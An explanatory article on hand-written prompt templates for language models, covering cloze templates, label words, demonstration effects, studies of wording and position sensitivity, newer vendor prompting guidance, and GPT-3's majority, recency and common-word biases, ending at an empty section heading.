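# Hand-written prompt templates for language models: how they work, and why they bias results and fall short of the best

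## What a prompt template is and how it makes a model do a task

A prompt template is fixed text with a gap for an input and a place for an answer. People write templates to get a language model, a program that predicts text, to do a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative or translating a sentence. Someone who wants to sort reviews might add the words "It was" and a blank to the end of each one, then see which word the model predicts for the blank. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, which here is the review plus the added words. Researchers call a prompt hand-written, or manual, when a person chose the wording by intuition and trial, without a search program.

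Before templates, people usually handled a new language task by collecting labelled examples and training a model on them. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the early work, describes prompting as the reverse, in which the model stays the same and the user rewrites the task to resemble what the model did in training. One of its examples is the social-media post "I missed the bus today." If the user adds "I felt so" and a blank, a model that predicts an emotion word has in effect classified the post's emotion, although nobody trained it to do so. If the user writes "English:" before the same post and "French:" after it, the most likely continuation is a French translation.

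### What the model computes

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to one. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in February 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model doesn't directly output a judgment of a film, so a template can only work by changing the probabilities it gives to tokens.

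Which position in the text the list is about depends on the kind of model. The GPT models continue a text. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, write the probability of a whole text as a product, in which s₁ is the first token, s₂ the second, and so on:

p(text) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. To write, it picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, on 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

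BERT, a Google model, and its successor RoBERTa fill gaps instead. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15 percent of the tokens in each training passage at random, replaced most of them with the placeholder [MASK], and trained the model to recover the originals. BERT predicts a missing token from the words on both sides of it, while a GPT model uses only the words to the left. Psychologists and teachers call a fill-in-the-blank exercise a cloze test, and researchers borrowed the name for templates with a blank to fill.

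Templates can be fill-in-the-blank (cloze) or continuation (prefix). In a fill-in-the-blank template, the gap can sit anywhere, even before the input, as in "Overall, it was a [MASK] movie. I love this movie." from *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022). In a continuation template, everything comes before the answer. For example, *Do prompt positions really matter?* (2023) puts the question "Is this review positive or negative?" after a review, and presents this alongside a fill-in-the-blank version of the task. Liu and colleagues recommend the type that matches the model's training, with blanks for BERT and its relatives and continuations for the GPT series. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a later survey, associates blanks with earlier models and continuations with modern ones. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a blank and is almost the same for continuations.

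### One review, worked through

Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, use the template "[review] It was [MASK]." Inserting the review "No reason to watch it." gives the prompt "No reason to watch it. It was [MASK]." The word "great" stands for the positive class and "terrible" for the negative one. These are the label words, and the rule that assigns a word to each class is called a verbalizer, a term from Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*.

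The model now returns its probabilities for the masked position. Suppose "great" gets 0.03 and "terrible" gets 0.12. Both numbers are invented, to keep the sums easy. Thousands of other tokens, "boring" and "okay" among them, share the remaining 0.85. Only two answers count, so the user drops everything else and rescales the two numbers until they add up to one:

p(positive) = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.12) = 0.2

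p(negative) = 0.12 / (0.03 + 0.12) = 0.8

The larger number wins, and the prediction is negative. For any set of classes Y, with T(x) for the prompt that the template makes out of input x and M(y) for the label word of class y, the formula is

p(y | x) = P([MASK] = M(y) | T(x)) / Σ P([MASK] = M(y′) | T(x))

where the sum runs over all classes y′ in Y. Gao and colleagues write the same quantity in terms of the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. Each score is the product of a vector h, which the model computes at the gap, and a vector w that it stores for each word of the vocabulary:

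p(y | x) = exp(w_M(y) · h) / Σ exp(w_M(y′) · h)

The two versions agree because turning scores into probabilities divides every exponential by the same total, and that total cancels.

Rescaling discards how much probability the model gave the two words in total. If it had given "great" 0.0003 and "terrible" 0.0012, the rescaled probabilities would still be 0.2 and 0.8, even though the model would be treating both words as very unlikely ways to finish the sentence. A prediction of 0.8 therefore doesn't show that the template suits the task. It also doesn't show how the two words would have compared without a review, which matters later.

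Other tasks use the same method with different words. For a five-point rating, Liu and colleagues suggest "excellent", "good", "OK", "bad" and "horrible". To test whether two sentences agree, Schick and Schütze put the blank between them, as in "Mia likes pie? [MASK], Mia hates pie." They then compare how likely the model is to fill the blank with "Yes" or "No".

With a GPT model, the user reads off the probabilities for the next token. To classify a review, *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) uses a template with "Input:", the review and then "Sentiment:", and compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word. Longer answers come out less probable simply because each additional token multiplies the probability by another number below one. To correct for this, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper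 that introduced GPT-3, compares the likelihood per token on most multiple-choice tasks.

### Solved examples in the prompt, and examples for training

The prompt about the film contains no solved example, so it is a zero-shot prompt. A user can also put solved examples, called demonstrations, before the new input. Zhao and colleagues use two, "Subpar acting." with the sentiment "Negative" and "Beautiful film." with "Positive", followed by the new review in the same format with its sentiment left blank. A prompt with one demonstration is one-shot, and one with several is few-shot. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still uses all three terms. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could process at once. Demonstrations don't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. They affect the prediction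 only as part of the prompt's text, so their effect doesn't carry over to the next prompt.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3 percent right with no demonstration, 68.0 percent with one and 71.2 percent with many. Demonstrations help partly by showing the model what form the answer should take. The LAMBADA test asks for the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage marks that word as the last, so a model can lose points by predicting a word that fits but doesn't end the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the test as a blank, followed by an arrow and the answer, and GPT-3 scored 86.4 percent with several demonstrations in that format. It had scored 76.2 percent with no demonstrations in a different format, and it scored only 72.5 percent with one demonstration in the new format. Brown and colleagues suspected that models need several examples to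 recognise the pattern.

Developers can also use labelled examples to change the model's weights. In ordinary fine-tuning, the developer adds a small classifier with random starting values to the model and trains both on the new task. For two classes on RoBERTa-large, Gao and colleagues count 2,048 new parameters, and in the setting they study, there may be only 32 examples to train them. In prompt-based fine-tuning, the developer puts each training example into the template, computes p(y | x) by the formula above and adjusts the weights to make the correct label word more probable. This adds no parameters, because the model already has vectors for "great" and "terrible".

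"Few-shot" also describes this kind of training. Gao and colleagues use the term for training that changes the weights using a small set of examples, while Brown and colleagues use it for giving the model demonstrations without changing the weights. A few-shot prompt is always a prompt that contains demonstrations.

### From task cues to GPT-3

The best-known early test of whether a few well-chosen words can make a model do a task used GPT-2. Radford and colleagues ended news articles with "TL;DR:", which usually signals a summary online, and took what the model wrote next as its summary. Without the cue, the average score for word overlap with human summaries fell from 21.4 to 15.0, so the cue did steer the model. The summaries were still poor, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. The researchers also got answers to questions about a document by ending the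 prompt with "A:", and translations by listing pairs of the form "english sentence = french sentence" and leaving the last one unfinished. They attributed these results to ordinary web text already containing such tasks, and printed passages from the training data in which a writer quotes some French and then gives the English.

In January 2020, Schick and Schütze combined hand-written templates with training in a method called pattern-exploiting training (PET). They make a good argument for the template, using restaurant reviews as an example. One review praises a pizza and has one label, while another mentions cheaper sushi elsewhere and has a different label. These two examples alone don't show which label belongs to a third review that calls the pizza average and not worth the price. The answer is obvious once someone adds that the question is whether the text mentions prices, and a template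 can include that information.

PET fine-tunes a copy of the model for each of several templates, uses the copies together to label a large pool of unlabelled text, and trains an ordinary classifier on the result. With ten labelled examples, ordinary training reached 21.1 percent accuracy on predicting restaurant ratings from one to five stars and 25.0 percent on sorting news into four topics, which is about what guessing would give. PET reached 52.9 and 87.5 percent. Some of this gain comes from the unlabelled text, so it does not measure the effect of the templates alone. The gain also shrinks with more labelled examples. With 1,000, PET led by 64.8 to 63.0 percent on the ratings and tied at 86.9 percent on the news.

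GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues tested it on more than two dozen datasets using hand-written prompts and no fine-tuning. They reported that fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. Zhao and colleagues list other advantages of prompting: changing the prompt immediately gives a new classifier, people without technical training can make one, and a single copy of the model serves every task.

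### What instruction tuning changed

All of these are base models, trained only to predict text. If the prompt is a review followed by the question of whether it is positive or negative, an answer is a plausible continuation, but so is another question, as on a worksheet. This is why early templates often consist of an unfinished sentence that the right answer would complete.

Developers have since trained models further to follow instructions, partly on examples of good responses and partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of the model's responses to guide training. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, a 2024 review, notes that RLHF particularly improves zero-shot performance. The chat assistants of 2025 and 2026 are instruction-tuned models, and a template for one of them is mostly an instruction that names the label words,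 instead of a text with a blank for them to fill, such as "Decide whether the following review is positive or negative. Answer with one word."

The answer is now free text. The model may write "Negative", "The review is negative", or a remark that this viewer would not recommend the film. The procedure that marks an output right or wrong is called the scoring rule. A rule that accepts only the bare word "negative" fails two of these three answers, though all three are correct. A rule that looks for the word anywhere in the text will eventually count "not negative" as negative. Comparing the probabilities of two words avoided this problem, because only those two words could be the answer. That comparison often doesn't work now, since the first token of a chat model's reply may be "The", and some services return text without probabilities.

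### Two complaints about hand-written prompts

Hand-written prompts can bias a model's answers, as critics say, but they are not the only cause. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured some answers whatever the input said, and that the direction and size of this answer bias depended on the demonstrations, their order and the format. (Answer bias is different from social bias, the different treatment of groups of people.) They concluded that users who write prompts by hand cannot count on good accuracy, and they proposed a correction called contextual calibration, which estimates the bias from an input with no content and divides it out. Some of the bias comes from the model's training text, in which some words are more common than others, and a machine-made prompt is not guaranteed to avoid it.

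The other complaint is that hand-written prompts are not the best available. Liu and colleagues write that creating them takes time and experience, and that even experienced designers may miss the best one. Gao and colleagues call manual prompts "likely to be suboptimal" even after considerable effort. This is hard to deny, since people try only a few of the many possible wordings. The claim is informative only if we know how many points a hand-written prompt scores below the best one, and how many labelled examples a search program needs to close that gap. The number of examples matters because templates were attractive for needing few or none. Gao and colleagues warn that a search guided by only a few examples can easily overfit, choosing wording that suits those examples but few others.

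## Writing the template and choosing the label words

Whoever writes a fill-in-the-blank template has to decide which words go around the input, where the answer slot goes, and which label words stand for the classes. Gao and colleagues made these decisions for more than a dozen English tasks, going by intuition and by the formats of earlier papers. These are some of their choices:

| Task | Template | Label words |
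|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | [review] It was [MASK]. | great, terrible |
| Which of five grades does a review give? | [review] It was [MASK]. | great, good, okay, bad, terrible |
| Is a sentence subjective or objective? | [sentence] This is [MASK]. | subjective, objective |
| Is a sentence grammatical? | [sentence] This is [MASK]. | correct, incorrect |
| What type of answer does a question call for? | [MASK]: [question] | Expression, Entity, Description, Human, Location, Number |
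| Does the second sentence follow from the first? | [first]? [MASK], [second] | Yes, Maybe, No |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | [first] [MASK], [second] | Yes, No |

The filled-in question-type template looks like a heading, as in "Human: Who wrote Hamlet?" The template for entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) reads like a short dialogue, such as "A dog is running? Yes, an animal is moving." The label word is "Maybe" when the first sentence neither supports nor rules out the second. Subjectivity and grammar share the template "This is [MASK]." That wording doesn't indicate which of the two the model should judge, so only the label words describe the task.

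A template can also produce a score on a scale. Gao and colleagues choose one word for each end of the scale and average the two end values, weighted by the words' rescaled probabilities:

y = v_low × p(low word) + v_high × p(high word)

In the worked example, the review has a probability of 0.8 for "terrible" and 0.2 for "great". If "terrible" counts as 0 and "great" as 1, the review scores 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. They used this method to rate how similar two sentences are, with "No" as the lowest score and "Yes" as the highest. They also tried assigning several words to each class and found no significant gain.

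To see how much these choices matter, they ran a pilot study on film reviews and on entailment. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with each prompt on 16 labelled examples per class, and repeated this with five random draws of training and development examples. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last row for each task is ordinary fine-tuning, with no template.

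| Task | Template | Label words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | [review] It was [MASK]. | great / terrible | 92.7 (0.9) |
| | same | good / bad | 92.5 (1.0) |
| | same | cat / dog | 91.5 (1.4) |
| | same | dog / cat | 86.2 (5.4) |
| | same | terrible / great | 83.2 (6.9) |
| | none | none | 81.4 (3.8) |
| Entailment | [first]? [MASK], [second] | Yes / Maybe / No | 77.2 (3.7) |
| | [first]. [MASK], [second] | same | 76.2 (3.3) |
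| | [first]? [MASK] [second] | same | 74.9 (3.0) |
| | [first] [second] [MASK] | same | 65.8 (2.4) |
| | [second]? [MASK], [first] | same | 62.9 (4.1) |
| | [first]? [MASK], [second] | Maybe / No / Yes | 60.6 (4.8) |
| | none | none | 48.4 (4.8) |

All of these scores come after training on 32 labelled reviews, from which a model can partly learn whatever label words the designer assigns to the classes. The table therefore measures how well each prompt helps a model learn from few examples. Without training, the same prompts could rank differently, and their scores could differ much more. A user who assigned "terrible" to the positive class and skipped the training would presumably get most reviews wrong.

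### The words around the input

In *GPT Understands, Too*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) give an example of how much a prompt's wording can change a model's accuracy without any training. They asked BERT which country a place is in, with four wordings of the question, and counted how often its most probable word was correct.

| Template | Right answers |
|---|---|
| [place] is located in [MASK]. | 31.3% |
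| [place] is located in which country or state? [MASK]. | 19.8% |
| [place] is located in which country? [MASK]. | 31.4% |
| [place] is located in which country? In [MASK]. | 51.1% |

Adding "In" before the slot raised accuracy by almost 20 points, and adding "or state" to the question lowered it by more than 11. Both effects make some sense in hindsight. Hardly anything except a place or a date fits after "In", and "Texas" is a reasonable answer to a question about a country or state, even though the test counts only the country as correct. Few people would have predicted the size of either effect. The plain question did no better than the plain statement.

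This example covers one of the benchmark's 41 types of fact, and Liu, Zheng and colleagues chose it to argue for their own method, P-tuning, which replaces the written words with trained vectors. Results for other types of fact may vary less with the wording. They also point out that finding a good wording by hand takes a large labelled set to compare candidates on, and that people who don't have one often end up fitting their wording to the test data.

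Punctuation is part of the wording too. In the entailment study above, replacing the question mark with a full stop lowered the score by 1.0 point and dropping the comma lowered it by 2.3, but the standard deviations are 3 or more, so five draws are too few to show whether either effect is real. *Pre-trained Token-replaced Detection Model as Few-shot Learner* (2022) repeated the comparison on another entailment dataset, MNLI. With the method of Gao and colleagues on a smaller RoBERTa, the best template had a full stop after the first sentence. With a new method built on ELECTRA, a model trained to spot replaced words instead of filling gaps, the question mark was best. The paper concludes that even a punctuation mark can matter a bit and that no general principle for designing templates emerges. That seems right for details this small, so a finding that question marks work well probably applies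 only to the model and dataset it came from.

### Where the answer slot goes

Position had a much larger effect than punctuation in the pilot study. Moving the slot from between the two sentences to the end lowered accuracy from 77.2 to 65.8 percent. With the slot in the middle, "Yes" or "No" opens a reply to the first sentence, as it often does in ordinary text. At the end, the slot follows two sentences with nothing to introduce an answer. The second template also lacks the question mark and the comma, so the whole 11.4-point drop can't be attributed to position. However, punctuation has small effects elsewhere in the table, which suggests that position accounts for most of the drop.

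Swapping the two sentences was even worse, at 62.9 percent, and this is harder to explain. "An animal is moving? Yes, a dog is running." is good English, arguably better than the version that scored 77.2 percent. A person reading the two aloud could not tell why the original order worked better for the model.

Junyu Mao and colleagues studied position more thoroughly in *Do prompt positions really matter?*. They took templates from earlier papers and changed only where the words stood. For a single sentence, the slot can come before or after the input, which leaves three gaps for prompt words. At least one gap must contain words, so there are 2 × (2³ − 1) = 14 arrangements. For a pair of sentences, there are three possible places for the slot and four gaps, which makes 3 × (2⁴ − 1) = 45. They fixed one template per arrangement before seeing any scores, choosing grammatical ones where they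 could. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each with 16 to 128 examples per class, again averaging over five draws.

The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst arrangements, then the gap between the best arrangement and the one in the earlier papers.

| Task | Best minus worst, 16 examples per class | Best minus worst, 128 examples per class | Best minus published, 16 | Best minus published, 128 |
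|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 5.1 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Product reviews (CR) | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Question type (TREC) | 3.3 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 17.8 | 18.1 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Yes/no questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 14.8 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 0 |

For single sentences, position matters little, and even less with more training data. For pairs, a bad arrangement lowers the score by at least 13 points, even with 128 examples per class. Published positions are often not the best ones, as Mao and colleagues emphasise, but the last two columns show that those in these hand-written templates came close. They scored within 4 points of the best of 14 or 45 arrangements at both training sizes, and they were the best for both kinds of review. The gap is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because the best of 45 scores is partly due to luck. Continuation templates did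 worse by this measure. On entailment with 32 examples per class, the best arrangement beat the published one by 7.0 points.

Some of the best templates are odd. On the passage questions with 32 examples per class, the best template puts "Question: ? Answer: ." after the passage, then the slot, then the question. It beat the sensible version, which puts the question after "Question:" and the slot after "Answer:", by 3.8 points. The best arrangement differed between tasks, and on the same task it could change with the number of training examples. The one regularity is that on RTE, as in the pilot study, templates usually did best with the slot between the two sentences.

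The same paper also tested models with no task-specific training, on ten tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and knowledge questions. The instruction went before the input, after it, or partly in both places. Without demonstrations, the average gap between the best and worst positions was 10.0 points for LLaMA-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and 11.8 points for an instruction-tuned version of the same model. Instruction tuning therefore hadn't made the model less sensitive to position, although the training had included templates with many different layouts. The gap was largest on film recommendation, where it reached 38 points for the instruction-tuned model. On that task, when LLaMA-13B saw demonstrations with written-out reasoning, it scored 15.2 points higher with the list of options before the request for a similar film than with the list after it.

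Mao and colleagues suspect that models favour whichever layout was common in their training data. They found that some layouts were more common than others in the templates used for instruction tuning. Most film-review templates placed the input between the instruction and the options, while news-summary templates often put it first. Consistent with their suspicion, instruction-tuned models that had seen the film-review dataset in training scored well in every position, and position made no difference for one of them. None of these models had more than 13 billion parameters, and the paper leaves open whether the results hold for models such as GPT-4.

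### The label words

The slot in these templates holds one token, so each label word has to be a single token in the model's vocabulary. The designer can otherwise choose any words. Gao and colleagues conclude from the review scores that accuracy improves as the words better match the meaning of the classes, but their results support a weaker claim. "Great" and "terrible" beat "good" and "bad" by 0.2 points, well within the variation between draws. "Cat" for positive and "dog" for negative, which have nothing to do with films, came only 1.2 points behind "great" and "terrible". The clear losses occur when the words are the wrong way round. With "terrible" for positive, training has to override the word's usual meaning, and after 32 examples accuracy averaged 83.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 6.9.

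Using "dog" as the label word for positive and "cat" for negative scored 5.3 points lower than the reverse. Neither word has a meaningful link to the classes, so the gap must have another cause. Part of it may be chance, since the standard deviation was 5.4, and part may be a bias towards answering with common words.

The ELECTRA study found the same pattern at the extremes, with meaningful words always beating both "dog" and "cat" and the reversed pair for both methods it tested. But arbitrary words hurt performance far more on a harder task than on film reviews. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested 13 sets of label words on RTE, a set of entailment problems with two classes. They used the template that had worked best for their smallest model, ALBERT, a relative of BERT with 235 million parameters. The template asks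 "Are we justified in saying that" the second sentence holds, and they changed only the label words.

With 32 training examples, using "yes" for entailment and "no" for its absence gave a median accuracy 22.2 points higher than the reverse. With arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", models often had trouble reaching 60 percent even with 64 examples, on a task where guessing gets about 50. Near-synonyms such as "agree" and "disagree", or "good" and "bad", are also natural ways to answer the question, but models learned much more slowly with them than with "yes" and "no", and the gap closed only at 256 examples. Adding a hint such as "True or false?" to the template to match the label words often made the results worse.

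These studies suggest that the choice of label words matters most when the task is hard and examples are few. Sentiment classification is easy enough that RoBERTa-large can learn to use almost any pair of label words from 32 examples. For entailment, the model needs a word that commonly appears in the label's position in the template, and a word with the right meaning may not be common enough there.

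### Does good wording work because of what it means?

It is natural to assume that a template works as an instruction, and that a model does better with a clear one for the same reason that a person does. Webson and Pavlick set out to test this. If a template works as an instruction, a wrong or irrelevant one should do harm. They wrote more than 30 templates for entailment in five categories:

| Category | What comes between or around the two sentences |
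|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" the second is true? |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" the second? |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Null | nothing |

They wrote all the templates before running the evaluation, to avoid picking convenient ones, and used "yes" and "no" as the label words in every comparison of templates. The models ranged from ALBERT to GPT-3 and included T0, which had been instruction-tuned on over 60 datasets with hundreds of hand-written prompts. T0's developers had kept entailment out of its training. Most models were fine-tuned on 4 to 256 examples, while GPT-3 got 16 demonstrations in its prompt.

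Webson and Pavlick found that models learned practically as fast with irrelevant templates, such as the remark about bonito flakes, as with instructive ones. This held for every model they trained, at any number of examples, and GPT-3 showed no practical difference either. Results for misleading templates varied by model. T0 did worse with extremely misleading templates than with moderately misleading ones, ALBERT and a 3-billion-parameter T5 model did the opposite, and GPT-3 performed about equally well with both. Only the null templates were consistently bad, and for GPT-3 they were the only category that differed significantly from the rest.

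One exception among the null templates fits the findings on position. In ALBERT, where the slot can go anywhere, putting it between the two sentences with no other text worked nearly as well as the average instruction once there were 32 training examples.

Without any examples, most models, including GPT-3, scored barely above chance, so the comparison was only informative for T0. T0++, the largest version and the one trained on the most datasets, was the only model whose scores differed significantly between instructive templates and every other category. But it scored 78 percent when the template was the question "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences in the test are grammatical, so a model answering that question would have said yes every time and scored 52.7 percent. When the template was a remark thanking God that Middle English had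 dropped most of its inflections, T0++ scored 72 percent.

Webson and Pavlick conclude that these models don't use prompts the way people use instructions, and they reject the common view that writing a good prompt takes expert knowledge of the task. The label words mattered more than the instruction. An irrelevant or misleading template with "yes" and "no" as labels often far outperformed a clear instruction with "cat" and "dog", though a person would find the second much easier, needing only to remember which answer each animal stood for.

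They consider two objections. The first is that the models may be unable to do entailment at all, in which case no instruction could help. This is a serious problem for the tests without examples, so they concentrate on models that have had some training and reach good accuracy. The second is that the models may understand the template and ignore it. But then all the categories should have scored the same, and the null templates and some of the misleading ones did worse, so something in the text around the input clearly helps.

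The good categories may help because of the part of the template they all share. The bonito template still separates the two sentences, puts the second in quotation marks followed by a question mark, and asks for "yes" or "no". This format strongly suggests a question about whether the second sentence is true. Webson and Pavlick found that punctuation had a large effect on irrelevant templates and that proper instructions seemed to suppress this effect. Layout and meaning therefore probably both help and can partly substitute for each other, but accuracy alone can't separate their effects.

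The experiment has limits that matter for its use today. Nearly all of the evidence comes from entailment, though the same pattern appeared on three other datasets. Most of the scores come after training on examples, which can show a model the task whatever the template contains. Only the T0++ test comes close to how people now use chat models, and T0++ was also the model most sensitive to the template's meaning. Still, the result justifies a simple control for anyone who believes that a particular instruction improves the score, which is to replace it with an irrelevant sentence of similar length and see whether the score drops.

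### Templates for the models of late 2026

On some of the strongest current models, developers can't compare the probabilities of label words. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, requests that use reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering, must leave out the settings that return token probabilities. Developers can turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Luna and some other models, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

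Developers who used Anthropic's Claude models could write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. This is called prefilling. It was the nearest thing to an answer slot and worked like a continuation template that ends in "Sentiment:", and developers used it for classification. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that models from Claude 4.6 on reject a request that ends in a prefilled reply. For classification, it recommends declaring the valid labels through a tool or through structured outputs, a feature that constrains the reply to a given form. The label words are now entries in a list, so the designer no longer has to find a sentence that they would complete naturally. The reply can only be one of them, which makes the scoring rule trivial.

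Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a general guide that may be older than Google's current models, still has a classification template in the old style. It gives three solved examples, labels each input "Text:" and ends with "The answer is:". In the printed result, the model repeats "The answer is:" before giving the label, so a strict scoring rule would mark the response wrong. The guide also shows a rewording that helps. When asked which of four genres *The Odyssey* belongs to, the model picks mythology but adds several lines of explanation. When the prompt calls the same question a multiple choice problem, the model replies with one short sentence.

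For film reviews, a template written along the lines of these guides might be:

> Classify the film review below by the reviewer's overall verdict. Choose "positive" if the reviewer would recommend the film and "negative" if not. A review that praises the acting but tells people to stay at home is negative.
>
> Review: [review]

Most of this text covers borderline cases, which the template "It was [MASK]." left entirely to the model's sense of the words "great" and "terrible". Anthropic suggests showing a prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, on the grounds that whatever confuses the colleague will confuse Claude too. That advice would not have been justified for the models Webson and Pavlick tested, which did as well with nonsense as with a clear request.

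The newer guides describe models that respond much more strongly to what instructions mean. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions anywhere in its input, and that unclear or conflicting ones may make it stop work early. It advises developers to check files the model can see for such conflicts and to state which instructions take priority. A model like this, asked whether a sentence is grammatically correct, should answer that question and so score close to 52.7 percent on Webson and Pavlick's test. A misleading template would then lower the score, and careful wording would matter because the model responds to its meaning, as people originally assumed.

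Much of the older advice still applies. Anthropic still recommends specific instructions, a sentence explaining the reason for an unusual rule, a role for the model, and varied examples that resemble the real inputs. It also recommends marking off instructions, examples and input with labelled tags, which serve the same purpose as "Input:" and "Question:" in earlier templates. Anthropic advises putting long documents near the top of the prompt, above the question, and Google's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash also places the question after the data. This advice is for long inputs, which for Anthropic means 20,000 tokens or more, so it matters little for a film review.

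The companies have mainly withdrawn advice about length, emphasis and step-by-step direction. Anthropic tells users of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to replace phrases like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" with plain requests, because wording meant to push older models into action can make the newer ones overreact. It also finds that a general request to think thoroughly often works better than a hand-written plan. Google warns that elaborate techniques designed for older models may make Gemini 3 models over-analyse, and suggests that people who used prompts to force step-by-step reasoning try a simpler prompt with a higher reasoning setting. OpenAI, in its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, advises users to describe the desired outcome and let the model decide how to reach it.

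Prompting guides sometimes disagree, even within one company. In its general guide, Google recommends always including examples and adds that clear examples can make the instructions unnecessary. A Google Cloud page lists constraints, context, an output format, examples and a closing recap as optional parts of a prompt, and lists asking the model to explain its reasoning as a best practice. This fits poorly with Google's advice to be concise with Gemini 3 models. Some of the difference is probably because the guides were written at different times. The Gemini 3 guidance is itself older than Gemini 4 Argon, which Google made generally available on October 13, 2026.

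These are manufacturers' recommendations, and they rarely come with the kind of table that Gao and colleagues or Mao and colleagues published. In one exception, *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, Anthropic reports that it cut more than 80 percent of the system prompt (the standing text that precedes every request) of Claude Code, its programming agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. That is good evidence that most of those instructions had stopped helping on coding tasks. It doesn't show that a shorter prompt would be better for classification, where the definition of the classes may be the only thing the model can't work out for itself.

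Templates therefore have to be checked again when the model changes. Anthropic asks developers to assume that any technique naming a specific model was measured only on that model, and to test it before using it on another. Google Cloud expects most applications to need few changes when moving to a new Gemini version, but notes that developers can't easily predict which prompts will need adjusting unless they test them.

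## How examples, their order and common words bias the answer, and how to correct it

When someone uses a prompt to classify a thousand reviews, the template and demonstrations stay the same and only the review changes. If the fixed part biases the model toward one answer, it does so for every review, and most of the errors favour that answer. Zhao and colleagues measured how large this bias was in GPT-3, and many later corrections build on their experiments.

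*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) tested the effect of demonstration order on SST-2, a balanced set of positive and negative film reviews, using the smallest of the three GPT-3 models it studied, with 2.7 billion parameters. It measured accuracy for ten sets of four demonstrations, each in all 24 possible orders. Reordering the same four demonstrations could move accuracy from 54.3 percent, close to guessing, to 93.4 percent. Order could also matter with only two demonstrations. The model scored 88.5 percent with a negative review first and a positive one second, and 51.3 percent with the same two reviews swapped.

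Adding demonstrations didn't reliably help, and accuracy still varied widely with 16 of them. On DBPedia, where the model sorts short descriptions into 14 topics, adding a single demonstration to a prompt that had none lowered average accuracy from 36.0 to 25.9 percent. A larger model did much better on film reviews. With four demonstrations, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 93.6 percent across different example sets, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, while the small model averaged 59.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points. But on sorting news into four topics, the large model's standard deviation was still 10.9 points.

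### Majority, recency and common words

Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases. The first is majority label bias, a tendency to give the most common answer among the demonstrations. They varied the mix of positive and negative reviews in four demonstrations and counted how often the small model answered "Positive". The model predicted the more common class far too often, although half of the test reviews were positive. In the extreme case of one demonstration, the model often repeated its label, which explains why one demonstration could be worse than none. The same bias appeared on LAMA, a test in which the model completes factual statements. With four demonstrations, 50.2 percent of the model's answers repeated an answer from the prompt, but only 24.7 percent of the correct answers did.

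Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. When two positive demonstrations were followed by two negative ones, the model strongly favoured "Negative". When three positive demonstrations were followed by one negative one, nearly 90 percent of its predictions were negative, so recency outweighed the majority in this prompt. On LAMA, the model repeated the answers of the first and second demonstrations about 8 percentage points too often, the third's answer 14.3 points too often, and the fourth's 16.1 points too often.

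Common token bias is a model's preference for words that occur often in its training text. It appears even when the prompt contains no demonstrations. On DBPedia, GPT-3 predicted the class "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the classes are the same size. Across the 14 classes, the correlation between how common a label word is and how often the model predicted it was 0.67. That accounts for a little under half of the variation, so other properties of the words or the topics must matter too. People choosing label words therefore have to consider how common the words are as well as what they mean.

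These biases can cancel each other. In the two-demonstration prompt that scored 88.5 percent, the last example was positive, so recency bias should have pushed the model towards "Positive". Since the model classified the reviews well, something else probably pushed it towards "Negative" by about the same amount. An order found by trial may work only because the biases happen to cancel, and a different template or model can change that.

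### A cut-off in the wrong place

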